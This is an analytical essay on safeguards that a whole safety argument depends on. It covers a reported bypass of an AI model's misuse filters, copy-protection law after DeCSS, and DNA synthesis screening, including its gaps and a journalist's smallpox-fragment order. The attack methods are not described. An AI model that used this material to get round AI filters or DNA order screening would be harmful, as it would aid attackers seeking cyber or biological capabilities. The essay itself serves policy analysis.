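# When One Safeguard Carries Too Much: How Policy Escalates After It Fails, and What Safety Cases Can Do About It

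## What it means for a safeguard to be load-bearing

A safeguard is load-bearing if a claim of safety depends on it so heavily that the rest of the argument can't support the claim when it fails. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic publicly released a model called Claude Fable 5, with filters meant to stop attackers from using its hacking capabilities. Three days later, after learning of a reported way to bypass the filters, the US government imposed export controls, and the company withdrew the model from all users until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Whether that response was sensible depends on how heavily the claim of safety relied on the filters, and on how much the reported technique actually bypassed.

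Locks on film discs and checks on synthetic DNA orders have the same problem. Engineers who build bridges and reactors have dealt with a version of it for much longer, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### The basic terms

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent a harm or limit its size. A childproof cap on a medicine bottle prevents poisoning, and a smoke alarm limits how many people a fire kills.

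A *control point* is a step that a would-be wrongdoer must pass through and where someone can check or block them, such as the security gate at an airport. In food safety, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly defines a "critical control point" as a step where control is possible and is essential to prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking chicken through is a familiar example. By calling a step critical, and therefore essential, a food producer admits that later steps will not make up for a failure there. People who set up control points against misuse often leave that unsaid.

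A *bypass* is any way of getting the result that a safeguard is meant to block. It can succeed even when the safeguard works as designed. For example, a teenager can bypass a shop's age check by getting an older cousin to buy the beer.

A *load-bearing* wall holds up the floor above it. The steel equivalent in a bridge is a "nonredundant steel tension member", which the federal bridge rules in eCFR's *§ 650.305 Definitions* define as a main steel part under tension whose failure may bring down some or all of the bridge, because nothing else can take over its load. The Silver Bridge over the Ohio River hung from chains of such parts, called eyebars. On 15 December 1967, one eyebar fractured at a defect a tenth of an inch deep, and the bridge fell in rush-hour traffic, killing 46 people, according to Hartmann and Weingroff's *Happy 50th Anniversary*, a history of the federal bridge inspection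 standards. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) attributes the total collapse to the lack of any structural redundancy.

In policy, a safeguard is load-bearing if its failure alone would make the whole argument for safety fail. The eyebar's failure brought down the bridge, whereas the failure of a safeguard against misuse immediately removes the reason for believing that people are safe. The harm itself may come later or never, because someone still has to want to cause it and be able to.

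Bridge engineers test whether a part is load-bearing by assuming it has already broken. *Clarification of Requirements for Fracture Critical Members* (Lwin, 2012), a Federal Highway Administration memo that the agency withdrew in 2022, let bridge owners exempt a well-made part from the most demanding inspections if a detailed analysis showed that the bridge would stand and carry traffic with that part completely fractured. Such analyses had found redundancy in some bridges with only two main girders, which engineers had assumed had none. Owners had to keep the analysis on file because wear or heavier loads could make the part critical again. We can test an argument the same way, by removing one safeguard and checking whether what remains still supports the conclusion. As with bridges, people can be wrong about which safeguards are load-bearing, and a safeguard can become or stop being load-bearing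 even if the safeguard itself stays the same.

*Defence in depth* is the use of several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. A nuclear plant, for example, combines access controls, physical barriers, backup safety systems and emergency plans. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Defense in depth* gives the aim as ensuring that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". Most of the benefit depends on the layers failing independently. Two layers that each miss one attempt in ten will together miss about one in a hundred, provided that an attempt that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

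That proviso no longer holds in a *common-cause failure*, when several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets technical standards, says in a note to its definition that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. The standard example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's power lines. The reactors shut down as designed, and the plant had diesel generators and batteries for such a power loss. Then a tsunami came over walls built too low and flooded the generators and some of the batteries, and three reactors melted down, as Gil describes in *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The plant had several layers of protection, but most of its backup power depended on the wall keeping the sea out, which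 made the wall load-bearing for the other layers.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators in nuclear power and aviation already write them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes them for the most capable AI systems and divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a small road bridge, the objective might be that it will not collapse under traffic. The argument would be that the girders can carry the load and that the others would hold if one cracked. The evidence would be an inspection and a load calculation, and the scope would be vehicles under the weight shown on the sign. If the argument left out the claim about the other girders, any reader could see that each girder was load-bearing.

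That visibility is the main appeal of safety cases. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who object that an adequate safety case is very hard to write and review, so a poor one may give false assurance. There is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, though most practitioners think it does.

### Why policymakers like a single control point

Wrongdoers are hard to find among a large number of honest people. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) analysed one legal response, which is to impose liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can refuse to sign a fraudulent client's books. The regulator then has to watch the accountants, who are far fewer than their clients and easier to find because they have licences and known addresses.

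Synthetic DNA shows how strong the appeal can be. In *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA to order, about 70 per cent of them in the United States, China and the European Union. With research partners, it spent several months assessing more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and each order reveals who is buying and what they want to make, while an order for pipettes reveals much less.

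A well-placed check also puts little burden on honest people. IFP cites a study in which vetting a customer cost $1.18 with AI assistance, compared with $14.04 with a human reviewer. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, even though the company had tuned them to block some harmless requests. Such an average can hide a large burden on a small group of users. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model, so a working biologist lost much of the new model's benefit while most users noticed nothing.

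A single check is also easy to explain. A minister can describe a rule against shipping dangerous DNA to unvetted buyers in one sentence, while a long programme of vaccines, antibodies and protective equipment takes more explaining and more money. This simplicity may be part of why both the chemistry Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a public letter calling on Congress to make screening mandatory.

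These are good reasons, and the people who argue for control points rarely claim that they are enough on their own. IFP calls mandatory screening the most important step but only one part of the defences required. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis two "critical choke points" but says that no single intervention is sufficient.

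### How a safeguard comes to carry more than it should

Heavy reliance on one check can build up without anyone choosing it, often because other layers are never added. In Japan, Gil reports, plant operators assumed that the country's reactors were so safe that an accident on the scale of Fukushima was unthinkable, and neither regulators nor the government challenged them. Operators had too little training in managing a severe accident, and the measures against tsunamis were inadequate, because confidence in the existing defences had become a reason not to add more.

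DNA screening is in a similar but less extreme position. IFP presents it as a way to gain time until vaccines and other countermeasures are ready, which it expects to take years even if AI speeds up the research. Until then, screening has to provide much of the protection that those countermeasures would.

A safeguard can also stay the same while the capability it guards against grows. When microbiologists first built the poliovirus genome from scratch, in 2002, it cost $300,000; IFP puts the materials today at under $1,000. The high price kept people out, though nobody designed it as a safeguard, and as it fell, keeping them out depended more on whoever checks the orders. Lists of controlled items can also become less effective without changing. US rules put special controls on 63 agents and toxins, or about 150 counting export controls, and CSIS points out that checking against such a list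 works only until someone designs a dangerous organism that is not on it. When CSIS wrote, designing one was considerably beyond the most advanced AI systems, though it may have been closer than it appeared.

Something like this has already happened with AI models. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. By the launch of Fable 5, this filter had not got any worse, but Anthropic was no longer certain it was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore widened the block to most of biology and chemistry.

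Finally, a safeguard can become load-bearing when a decision makes permission to release a model depend on it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an earlier model of Fable 5's class only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and said that general release would have to wait for safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. In June it judged its safeguards strong enough. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, are the same underlying model, and Anthropic acknowledged that without safeguards its capabilities could cause serious damage in the wrong hands. Because the general release depended on the safeguards, any later reason to doubt them was also a reason to question the release.

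No single filter was necessarily load-bearing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a strategy of defence in depth, with monitoring and 30-day retention of customer data to catch attacks that get past the filters. The case for release rested on all of these layers together. A list of the layers does not show whether that case would have held without one of them.

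### Weak, load-bearing, or both

A safeguard is load-bearing if no other safeguard would hold once people got past it. Weakness is a different property, which means that people can get past the safeguard easily. The complaint that a policy "rests on a weak safeguard" combines these two separate claims. A "no running" sign at a swimming pool is weak, but very little depends on it when a lifeguard is on duty. A climber's rope is load-bearing and extremely strong.

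Bridge engineers insist that load-bearing parts also be strong. Lwin required tougher steel, stricter certification of the workshop and extra inspection during fabrication for tension members with no parallel member to take over their load. The Silver Bridge eyebar was load-bearing from the day the bridge opened in 1928, but its weakness was discovered only when it fractured almost forty years later.

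A weak safeguard needs repair, while a load-bearing one needs another layer or, where none is possible, to be made and inspected as carefully as critical steel. If a safeguard is both weak and load-bearing, the problem is urgent, and it may be reasonable to suspend whatever it protects until either the weakness or the dependence is fixed.

A bypass is evidence that a safeguard is weak, but on its own it is almost no evidence of how load-bearing the safeguard is, because that depends on what else stands between the attacker and the harm. Officials who miss this may treat the defeat of a minor layer as the collapse of the whole defence, or take a long record without a bypass as a sign that the defence depends little on the safeguard.

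### From reliance to lasting rule

When rules tighten after a safeguard fails, a plausible account of what happened has five steps:

1. *Reliance*: people come to depend on one safeguard, by design or by one of the routes above.
2. *Bypass*: someone gets the blocked result anyway, or shows that it is possible.
3. *Interpretation*: officials, companies and the public decide whether the bypass is an isolated flaw or a sign that the whole approach has failed.
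4. *Response*: those with authority repair the safeguard, restrict access or withdraw the product.
5. *Lasting rule*: part of the response becomes law or standing practice and outlives the episode.

Interpretation leaves the most room for disagreement. Anthropic called the reported Fable 5 bypass narrow, while the government treated it as grounds for export controls. They had no agreed standard for choosing between the two readings.

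The Silver Bridge case followed much the same steps, although investigators traced the collapse to one small crack rather than an attacker. Officials took the collapse as a warning about bridges in general. The Federal Highway Administration announced a safety review of 511,000 highway bridges, giving priority to those built before 1935. Congress called for national inspection standards in 1968, and the standards of 1971 required a trained inspector to examine each bridge they covered at least every two years.

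The extensive regulation that followed one broken bar was an *escalation*, meaning a move to broader, stricter or costlier restrictions after a safeguard fails. The evidence suggests that it was justified. According to Hartmann and Weingroff, the agency classed 88,900 of the country's 563,500 highway bridges as critically deficient in its first report on bridge replacement, in November 1971. This count suggests that the danger extended well beyond the bridge that fell. Hartmann and Weingroff also praise the programme's "overwhelming success", but that is weaker evidence because they were writing for the agency that runs it.

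*Overreach* is escalation that imposes a greater burden than the newly revealed risk justifies, or that does not reduce that risk. It is a separate claim, and whoever makes it has to show, case by case, what the bypass gave an attacker beyond the tools they already had, and whether the new restriction removed that advantage without imposing too great a burden. Anthropic objected that one narrow finding should not be cause for recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That may be right, but a company whose product had just gone off the market would probably make this argument whether or not it was right.

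Copy protection, DNA synthesis screening and AI model safeguards are test cases for the five steps. Rules tightened in all three fields, so these cases can show how escalation proceeds and when it becomes overreach, but not how often a safeguard fails without anyone changing the rules.

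## Copy protection: laws built around locks that could be broken

Copy protection has the longest record of the three cases, and its steps came in an unusual order. Film studios wanted a lock and a law to back it up, and they got both before anyone broke the lock. The law lasted, and the arguments after the bypass were about how much further to go. Some people in Congress and at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting, wanted to require locks in almost every device that could play or receive digital media. None of those wider requirements took effect.

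### A lock that ships with its keys

Each copy of a videotape looks worse than the tape it was made from. Digital copies don't degrade in this way, so when the studios prepared to sell films on DVD in the mid-1990s, they worried that one disc could supply any number of perfect copies. To prevent this, they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000).

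CSS scrambles the film with a mathematical formula. To unscramble it, a player needs a set of digital keys, some on the disc and some inside the player. Manufacturers could get the keys by paying an administrative fee of about $9,200 for each line of business and signing a licence. The licence required them to keep the keys secret and to build players that would show a film without letting the owner copy it. This is Kraakman's gatekeeper strategy, because the studios had to watch a few hundred manufacturers instead of millions of viewers.

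The design has a weakness that no choice of formula can remove. Encryption normally protects a message between two people who share a key from a third person who doesn't have it. With a DVD, the customer is both the person who is supposed to see the film and the person who might copy it. To show the film, the player has to contain everything needed to unscramble the disc. A manufacturer can hide the keys inside the player, but a curious owner can examine it at home for as long as they like. By the summer of 2000, more than five million American households owned a DVD player.

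Replacing a broken lock would also be hard, because a new system might make all those players obsolete. The studios had been reluctant to release digital films until they thought the safeguards were adequate, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). They acted as if protecting their films depended on CSS, whether or not it did.

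### A law against lock-picking, passed in advance

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in October 1998, partly to carry out a 1996 treaty that required legal protection for technical locks on copyrighted works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* gives the full text of the key part, section 1201, which contains two main bans.

The first is on circumvention. Without the copyright owner's authority, nobody may unscramble, decrypt or otherwise bypass a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A House committee compared circumvention to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book.

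The second ban, on tools, forbids making, importing, offering or trafficking in a product or service if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. A parallel ban covers tools that defeat limits on copying rather than access. As written, all these bans apply even if nobody infringes copyright, but US appeals courts have disagreed about whether to read a link to infringement into the law.

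Congress knew that locks would also block lawful uses, such as copying a film clip for a class. So every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, considers exemptions for particular kinds of copyrighted work. In 2024, the Librarian allowed people to bypass digital locks to repair commercial kitchen equipment, including the soft-serve machines in fast-food restaurants. But these exemptions lift only the first ban, so a company that sold restaurant owners a tool for getting past the lock on a broken machine could still be breaking the law.

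The statute also has permanent but conditional exceptions for some research. Someone studying encryption has to make a good-faith effort to get permission first, and a court deciding whether they qualify must consider their training and whether they told the copyright owner what they found.

Congress was more cautious about the design of devices. Section 1201 does not require makers of electronics and computers to build products that respond to any particular lock. The exception is analogue video recorders, which from 2000 had to respond to a specific copy-control signal. Even then, copyright owners could use the signal to stop people from copying rented tapes and pay-per-view films, but not from recording ordinary free television.

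Section 1201's ban on tools took effect when it was enacted in October 1998, and its ban on circumvention took effect two years later. DeCSS, the program that defeated CSS, appeared in September 1999, so section 1201 can't have been a reaction to it. A ban on breaking locks makes sense only if people can break them, and Congress was adding a legal layer for when they did. Anyone in the world could break the lock, but American courts could reach only some of those people.

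### DeCSS in court

Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, released DeCSS with two people he knew only online. The program turned a scrambled DVD into an ordinary computer file that anyone could copy. Within months, hundreds of websites offered it. One belonged to Eric Corley, the publisher of the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*. Eight film studios sued him in January 2000 under the ban on tools.

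Corley's side argued that a lock this weak did not "effectively" control access, so the law didn't protect it. Judge Lewis Kaplan disagreed. Under the statute, a lock need only require an authorised key in the ordinary course of events. On Corley's reading, the law would "offer protection where none is needed" and withhold it from locks that people could break. Kaplan's reading is sound, but it gives a copyright owner the same legal protection for a weak lock as for a strong one, and so less reason to build a strong one.

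Johansen testified that he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that then had no licensed player. Kaplan did not believe this was Johansen's only purpose. The Court of Appeals was more willing to accept his explanation, but the explanation did not change the outcome, because the ban on tools applies to a program that people could use for piracy even if its author only wanted to watch a film.

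The studios had little evidence of actual harm. They conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone using DeCSS on a particular film and then sending it over the internet. Their expert did trade *Sleepless in Seattle* for a pirated copy of *The Matrix* with a stranger in a chat room, which took about six hours. An investigator for the studios downloaded between five and ten more films. Kaplan still thought that the studios had already suffered serious injury. He reasoned that if a newspaper prints the combination to a bank vault, the bank has to change the lock even if nobody has used the combination.

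He also explained why copying programs are harder to control than printing presses. Book piracy had once been like an outbreak from a poisoned well, which officials can end by closing the well, because a publisher could trace pirated books to one press and shut it down. DeCSS was more like a contagious disease, which keeps spreading after officials find the first patient, because everyone who received the program could pass on a perfect copy.

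This comparison is also the best argument against the injunction Kaplan granted. Corley obeyed an early order to take DeCSS down, but he kept linking to other sites that had it, and by July 2000 his list had nearly 500 entries. His lawyers said an order to stop would be like locking the barn after the horse had gone. The District Court admitted that this possibility had "troubled" it. Kaplan answered that a defendant should not escape by making sure that others break the law too, and that someone who didn't yet have DeCSS might still get it from Corley. Those are fair grounds for holding Corley responsible, but they give little reason to expect that the injunction would reduce copying overall.

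Kaplan tried to keep the ruling narrow. He limited it to programs for bypassing access controls where there was no other practical way to prevent infringement. A website owner would be liable for a link only on clear and convincing evidence that they knew it led to such a program and wanted to spread it.

The Court of Appeals upheld the injunction in November 2001. It agreed with Corley that computer code can be speech, just as a recipe is. But DeCSS also let users decrypt DVDs with the click of a mouse, and the court held that the government could regulate that function. The court also rejected the argument based on fair use, the rule that lets people copy parts of a work for purposes such as criticism and teaching. It held that fair use does not guarantee a critic the most convenient or highest-quality way of copying.

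Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen, the main author of DeCSS, twice in 2003. But a magazine publisher who had reposted the program remained under a permanent injunction.

### The threat to Felten's team

Kaplan had relied partly on the testimony of Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, to explain what computer code is. Section 1201 soon caused trouble for Felten himself. In September 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to remove experimental digital watermarks, hidden signals meant to control copying. Felten and his colleagues removed most of them, gave up their claim to the prize money so that they could publish, and wrote a paper.

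In April 2001 a lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) warned Felten's team that publishing their paper could expose them to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They withdrew it from a conference that month, and the RIAA then said it had never intended to sue. In June the team sued for a ruling that they could publish, and in August they presented the work. They lost the case in November because the judge saw no live dispute.

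The paper came out only a few months late, and nobody went to court to stop it. But the episode showed how the law could discourage the people best placed to find a weak safeguard before anyone relied on it. A letter was enough to delay the paper because the researchers could not be sure how a court would apply the exception for encryption research.

### From punishing bypasses to redesigning devices

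Some copyright owners concluded that punishing people after they bypassed copy protection would never be enough. Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, circulated a draft bill in 2001 and introduced a revised version in March 2002 as the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act. The bill would have required copy protection in almost any hardware or software that could play or copy digital media. Industry and consumer groups would have had about a year to agree on a standard, after which the FCC would have written one.

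The Hollings bill would have reversed the 1998 compromise, in which Congress left manufacturers free to ignore particular locks. It would also have applied to nearly every computer, whereas CSS, the lock that had failed, protected films on disc. Technology companies fought the bill, and it died without a vote.

A few months later, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by four Microsoft engineers (Biddle, England and colleagues), put the whole approach in doubt. It used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital files without permission, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. In *DarkNet* (2002), a post on his blog Freedom to Tinker, Felten summarised the reasoning, which he called "break once, infringe anywhere", in three steps. First, people who want to share files will find a way. Second, once they can, a copying lock has to be perfect,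 because a single unlocked copy will supply everyone. Third, no lock is likely to be perfect.

The second step is demanding. Suppose a million people each try to open a lock, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of success. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99999 to the power of a million, or about one in 22,000. The lock stops 99.999 per cent of attempts and still almost certainly fails, because the first person to succeed can share the result with everyone else, whereas a burglar who breaks into one house doesn't unlock the others.

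The third step deserves some weight because the engineers worked for Microsoft, which itself sold copy-protection software. Biddle and colleagues expected file sharing to suffer setbacks, but wrote in their abstract that "the darknet genie will not be put back into the bottle". They also considered ways of shutting the networks down and judged that these would probably be ineffective, according to *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, a news report from the time. They therefore concluded that sellers were competing with free copies on price and convenience, and that stricter locks could make the legal product less attractive.

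The usual reply is that most people are not determined pirates, so a lock that an expert can open may still stop someone from making a copy for a neighbour. The FCC relied on this argument in 2003, when it adopted a narrower version of what Hollings had wanted.

### The broadcast flag

Digital television was broadcast unscrambled, and broadcasters feared that viewers would put programmes on the internet. They proposed a "broadcast flag", a few bits in the signal marking a programme that receivers should not pass on in unprotected form. The flag works only if receivers are designed to act on it, so the FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) required this of every device made from July 2005 onwards that could receive digital television, including computers. According to the FCC's summary of the rule, companies selling the key component had to get written promises from buyers that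 it would go only into compliant products.

The FCC conceded that the danger was "not imminent". By one estimate, uploading an hour of high-definition television over an ordinary home connection would take up to four days. But connections were getting faster, and every receiver sold in the meantime would ignore the flag for as long as it was in use. Next TV's *Court Won't Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag* reported that Viacom, which owned CBS, had threatened to stop the network's high-definition programmes if the FCC didn't act.

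Critics pointed out that older receivers would ignore the flag, people with some technical skill could build their own receivers, and high-quality analogue outputs carried no protection. The FCC did not really dispute this, but answered that any system could be bypassed and that CSS had remained a useful "speed bump" for most people even though DeCSS was freely available. In 2002, three years after CSS was broken, DVD sales and rentals brought in a record $11.6 billion, compared with $9.3 billion at the box office.

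Those figures are good evidence that the DVD business didn't depend on CSS staying unbroken. Bridge engineers have to imagine that a part has failed, but CSS really had been broken, and the business was still growing. The figures don't show that CSS was helping, though. People may have bought discs because they were cheap and downloading a film took hours, and there was no similar market in unlocked DVDs for comparison. The law may also have helped protect the business, because it kept copying programs out of ordinary shops. In 2004, for example, courts ordered 321 Studios to stop selling one.

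The reply about casual copying also fits the flag badly. The flag's stated purpose was to prevent "indiscriminate redistribution" over the internet, and a single unlocked copy is enough for that. A breakable lock can reduce the number of people who copy a programme for a friend, but the FCC said it didn't want to stop personal copying. The flag could still reassure the studios, and the FCC openly gave that as one of its reasons.

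The FCC rejected a stronger option, scrambling broadcasts at the source, because it would have made existing televisions obsolete. But even under the rule it chose, a disc recorded on a compliant machine would not have played on older DVD players. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that helped lead the legal challenge, writes in its case summary, *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, that the rule would also have ended the manufacture of open hardware for receiving high-definition television.

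In May 2005, two months before the deadline, a federal appeals court struck the rule down in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. The court held that Congress had given the FCC power over devices only while they receive a broadcast, and the flag affected only what they did afterwards. The agency had never claimed "such sweeping authority" in its seventy years, and one of the commissioners who voted for the rule had expressed doubt in writing that the agency had the power to issue it. The court did not decide whether the flag was a good idea.

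The head of the National Association of Broadcasters warned that viewers might lose the best programmes on local television and said he would ask Congress to authorise the flag, according to TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag*. Congress never did, and the FCC removed the defunct rules from its regulations in 2011. The networks kept broadcasting in high definition. Some valuable programmes, especially sport, have since moved to paid services, but more likely because of the money those services offer than because of the missing flag. The FCC had based its case on a forecast that owners would withhold their best material without protection, and that forecast was mostly wrong.

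### How the record labels gave up locks on downloads

Music companies had a harder problem than film studios, because ordinary CDs had no lock. In 2005 Sony BMG tried to add one by putting software on millions of discs. When a customer played a disc on a Windows computer, the software installed itself, hid from the user and interfered with copying. It also opened security holes that attackers could use. After a researcher exposed the software that October, the company faced lawsuits and recalled the discs.

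Section 1201 made this worse. Alex Halderman, a graduate student working with Felten, had already found security flaws in the software, but he delayed disclosing them for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about the Act, which left customers' computers exposed. In 2006, after the discs were off the market, the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for testing their security.

Music downloads, by contrast, moved away from locks. Early online shops sold songs with locks that tied them to particular software or players. In February 2007 Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, published an open letter asking the record labels to drop them. He wrote that shops had sold under 2 billion locked songs online in 2006, while the labels themselves had sold more than 20 billion unlocked ones on CD. Apple had its own reasons to make this argument, since European regulators were pressing it to open its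 locks to rival players. But the comparison was hard to rebut, because with more than 90 per cent of songs sold unlocked, locking the rest couldn't have prevented much copying.

EMI agreed to sell unlocked downloads that April. By early 2008 all four major labels were selling them through Amazon, and in January 2009 Apple announced that it would sell its whole catalogue unlocked.

The labels kept some control through streaming, which gradually replaced downloads and by 2024 brought in more than two-thirds of the industry's worldwide revenue, mostly from subscriptions. Streaming services do use encryption, but subscribers pay for access to a catalogue and lose it when they stop paying. The services also made the legal product easier to use than the pirated one, which is close to what Biddle and colleagues had recommended. Supporters of section 1201 give the law some of the credit. Copyright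 Alliance's *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures*, a statement from a group that represents rights holders, argues that protected access controls encouraged owners to put their work online in new ways. That is plausible for subscriptions, which would be hard to sell if customers could easily keep everything they played, but less convincing for music downloads, which survived without locks.

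### New uses for an old law

Section 1201 has outlasted most of the products that prompted it, and copyright owners have since used it against companies that collect data to train AI. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training AI models on books was fair use on the facts before them. Such rulings give copyright owners more reason to sue over how a company got its material. A circumvention claim can succeed even where the later use is fair, at least under the Court of Appeals' reading in Corley's case.

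In September 2025, record companies added such a claim to their suit against the AI music company Suno, alleging that it had bypassed YouTube's protections to copy songs. The next month, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-collection firms, accusing them of bypassing Google's controls to collect Reddit posts from search results. Reddit had not built those controls, and its users own the copyright in most of the posts.

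Section 1201 covers even weak locks, as Kaplan had held, but it doesn't cover mere requests. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had violated the section by ignoring robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign.

### Who bore the cost

The stricter rules had little effect on determined pirates, since DeCSS remained available online. They mostly hurt people who had no wish to pirate anything but were easy to find and had something to lose. Felten's team had to withdraw a paper and hire lawyers. Linux users could not lawfully get a program like DeCSS to watch discs they had bought. Sony BMG customers who bought music got copy protection that made their computers less secure.

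The broadcast flag also threatened lawful uses of television. A librarian at North Carolina State University told the court that her library helped a Spanish teacher put short television clips online, behind a password, for students taking the course remotely. The flag would probably have stopped this, though nobody disputed that it was legal. The American Foundation for the Blind worried that the flag would make it harder to adapt equipment and programmes for people who can't see a screen. The FCC replied that existing legal exceptions still applied, but an exception is of limited help to someone whose equipment blocks the use it permits.

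The exemptions granted every three years reduce these harms, but the people who need them have to show that the ban is hurting them. Although the Copyright Office has made renewals simpler since 2018, each new use needs a fresh case. In 2024 the Office advised against an exemption for researchers who wanted to test AI models for bias and other failures. It thought the researchers' main obstacle was the AI companies' control over their own services, including the power to close accounts, and an exemption from section 1201 would not have changed that.

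## DNA synthesis screening: from voluntary checks to binding rules

Congress gave film locks legal protection before anyone had broken one. With synthetic DNA, a journalist and then several teams of scientists exposed gaps in the checks on orders before any binding rule was in place, and for most of twenty years the US government responded with advice that companies were free to ignore. A binding rule was due to start in April 2025, but nine days after the start date the White House ordered a replacement, which did not appear until November 2026.

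### What happens to an order

To order a gene, a researcher sends a company what is in effect a text file, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units that form a DNA chain. The company makes the molecule and ships it in a vial, often within days, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes.

Companies that screen orders check both the DNA sequence and the buyer. Software compares the sequence with databases of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. US guidance from 2010 used a "best match" test, which flagged any part of an order that resembled a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything else on record. The test would flag a gene unique to anthrax bacteria but not one they share with harmless soil bacteria.

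The company also confirms who the customer is and looks for warning signs, such as an odd payment method or a project that doesn't fit the customer's job. If the software finds a match, a human expert reviews the order. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a history by RAND Corporation researchers, reviewers at member firms of the main industry consortium can accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or reject it. The 2010 guidance advised companies that could not settle their doubts to contact the FBI.

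A company does not have to refuse every order flagged by screening, because some buyers, such as vaccine developers, have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses. The reviewer's job is to tell them apart from buyers who have no good reason. Unlike film studios, a DNA company can hold the DNA until it is satisfied that the order is legitimate.

Expert review is the expensive part of screening. The price of DNA has fallen steadily but the cost of employing biologists has not, so screening makes up a growing share of the cost of filling an order. This means a company that skips screening can charge less than one that does it.

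The databases are also incomplete. In 2010 a National Academies study concluded that scientists could not yet predict from a genetic sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Companies therefore had to rely on lists of known threats, which miss anything new.

### Why check the order

A virus design can be sent as a computer file, and AI models can now help write one, but it can't infect anyone until someone turns it into a molecule. Most laboratories pay a company to do that. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) traces the focus on this step to a 2006 report from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. The paper argues that this step is still the best place to stop misuse, even though AI tools now assist with nearly every other stage of making a biological weapon.

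Screening matters more for some pathogens than for others. Smallpox no longer circulates, so someone without access to the few official stocks would have to build the virus. For a microbe that still infects people or animals, ordering DNA is only one of several ways to get it. Specialists whom Epstein and colleagues cite also stress that a piece of DNA is far from a working virus, and that much of the skill needed comes from practice rather than written instructions. How much an attacker gains from an order that slips through screening may therefore vary widely.

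Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA on the premises. A lab that owns one does not have to order DNA from a supplier, so checks have to be built into the machine or made when it is sold.

### A newspaper buys a piece of smallpox

Some companies screened orders before any public embarrassment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the US firm Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. The scientists who built poliovirus from scratch in 2002 described their work as a warning.

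In December 2004, before anyone had tried to synthesise the smallpox virus, Congress made doing so without authorisation a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law covered any virus with more than 85 per cent of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included vaccinia, the related virus used as a vaccine. DNA companies feared that an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious felony, and in 2006 the advisory board recommended repealing the law. A ban on making smallpox is easy to defend, but the law's broad definition threatened useful work without making anyone safer.

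In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and ordered 78 letters of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000, for delivery to a house in London. Scientists had advised him on how to keep the piece harmless. The article reported that many companies screened their orders only sometimes or not at all, and it prompted calls for regulation.

That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common checks. Epstein and colleagues infer from the timing that companies "likely" took the article as a warning. It is better documented that the founders wanted to prevent misuse, but also to lobby for sensible rules and avoid more laws like the one from 2004. The group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

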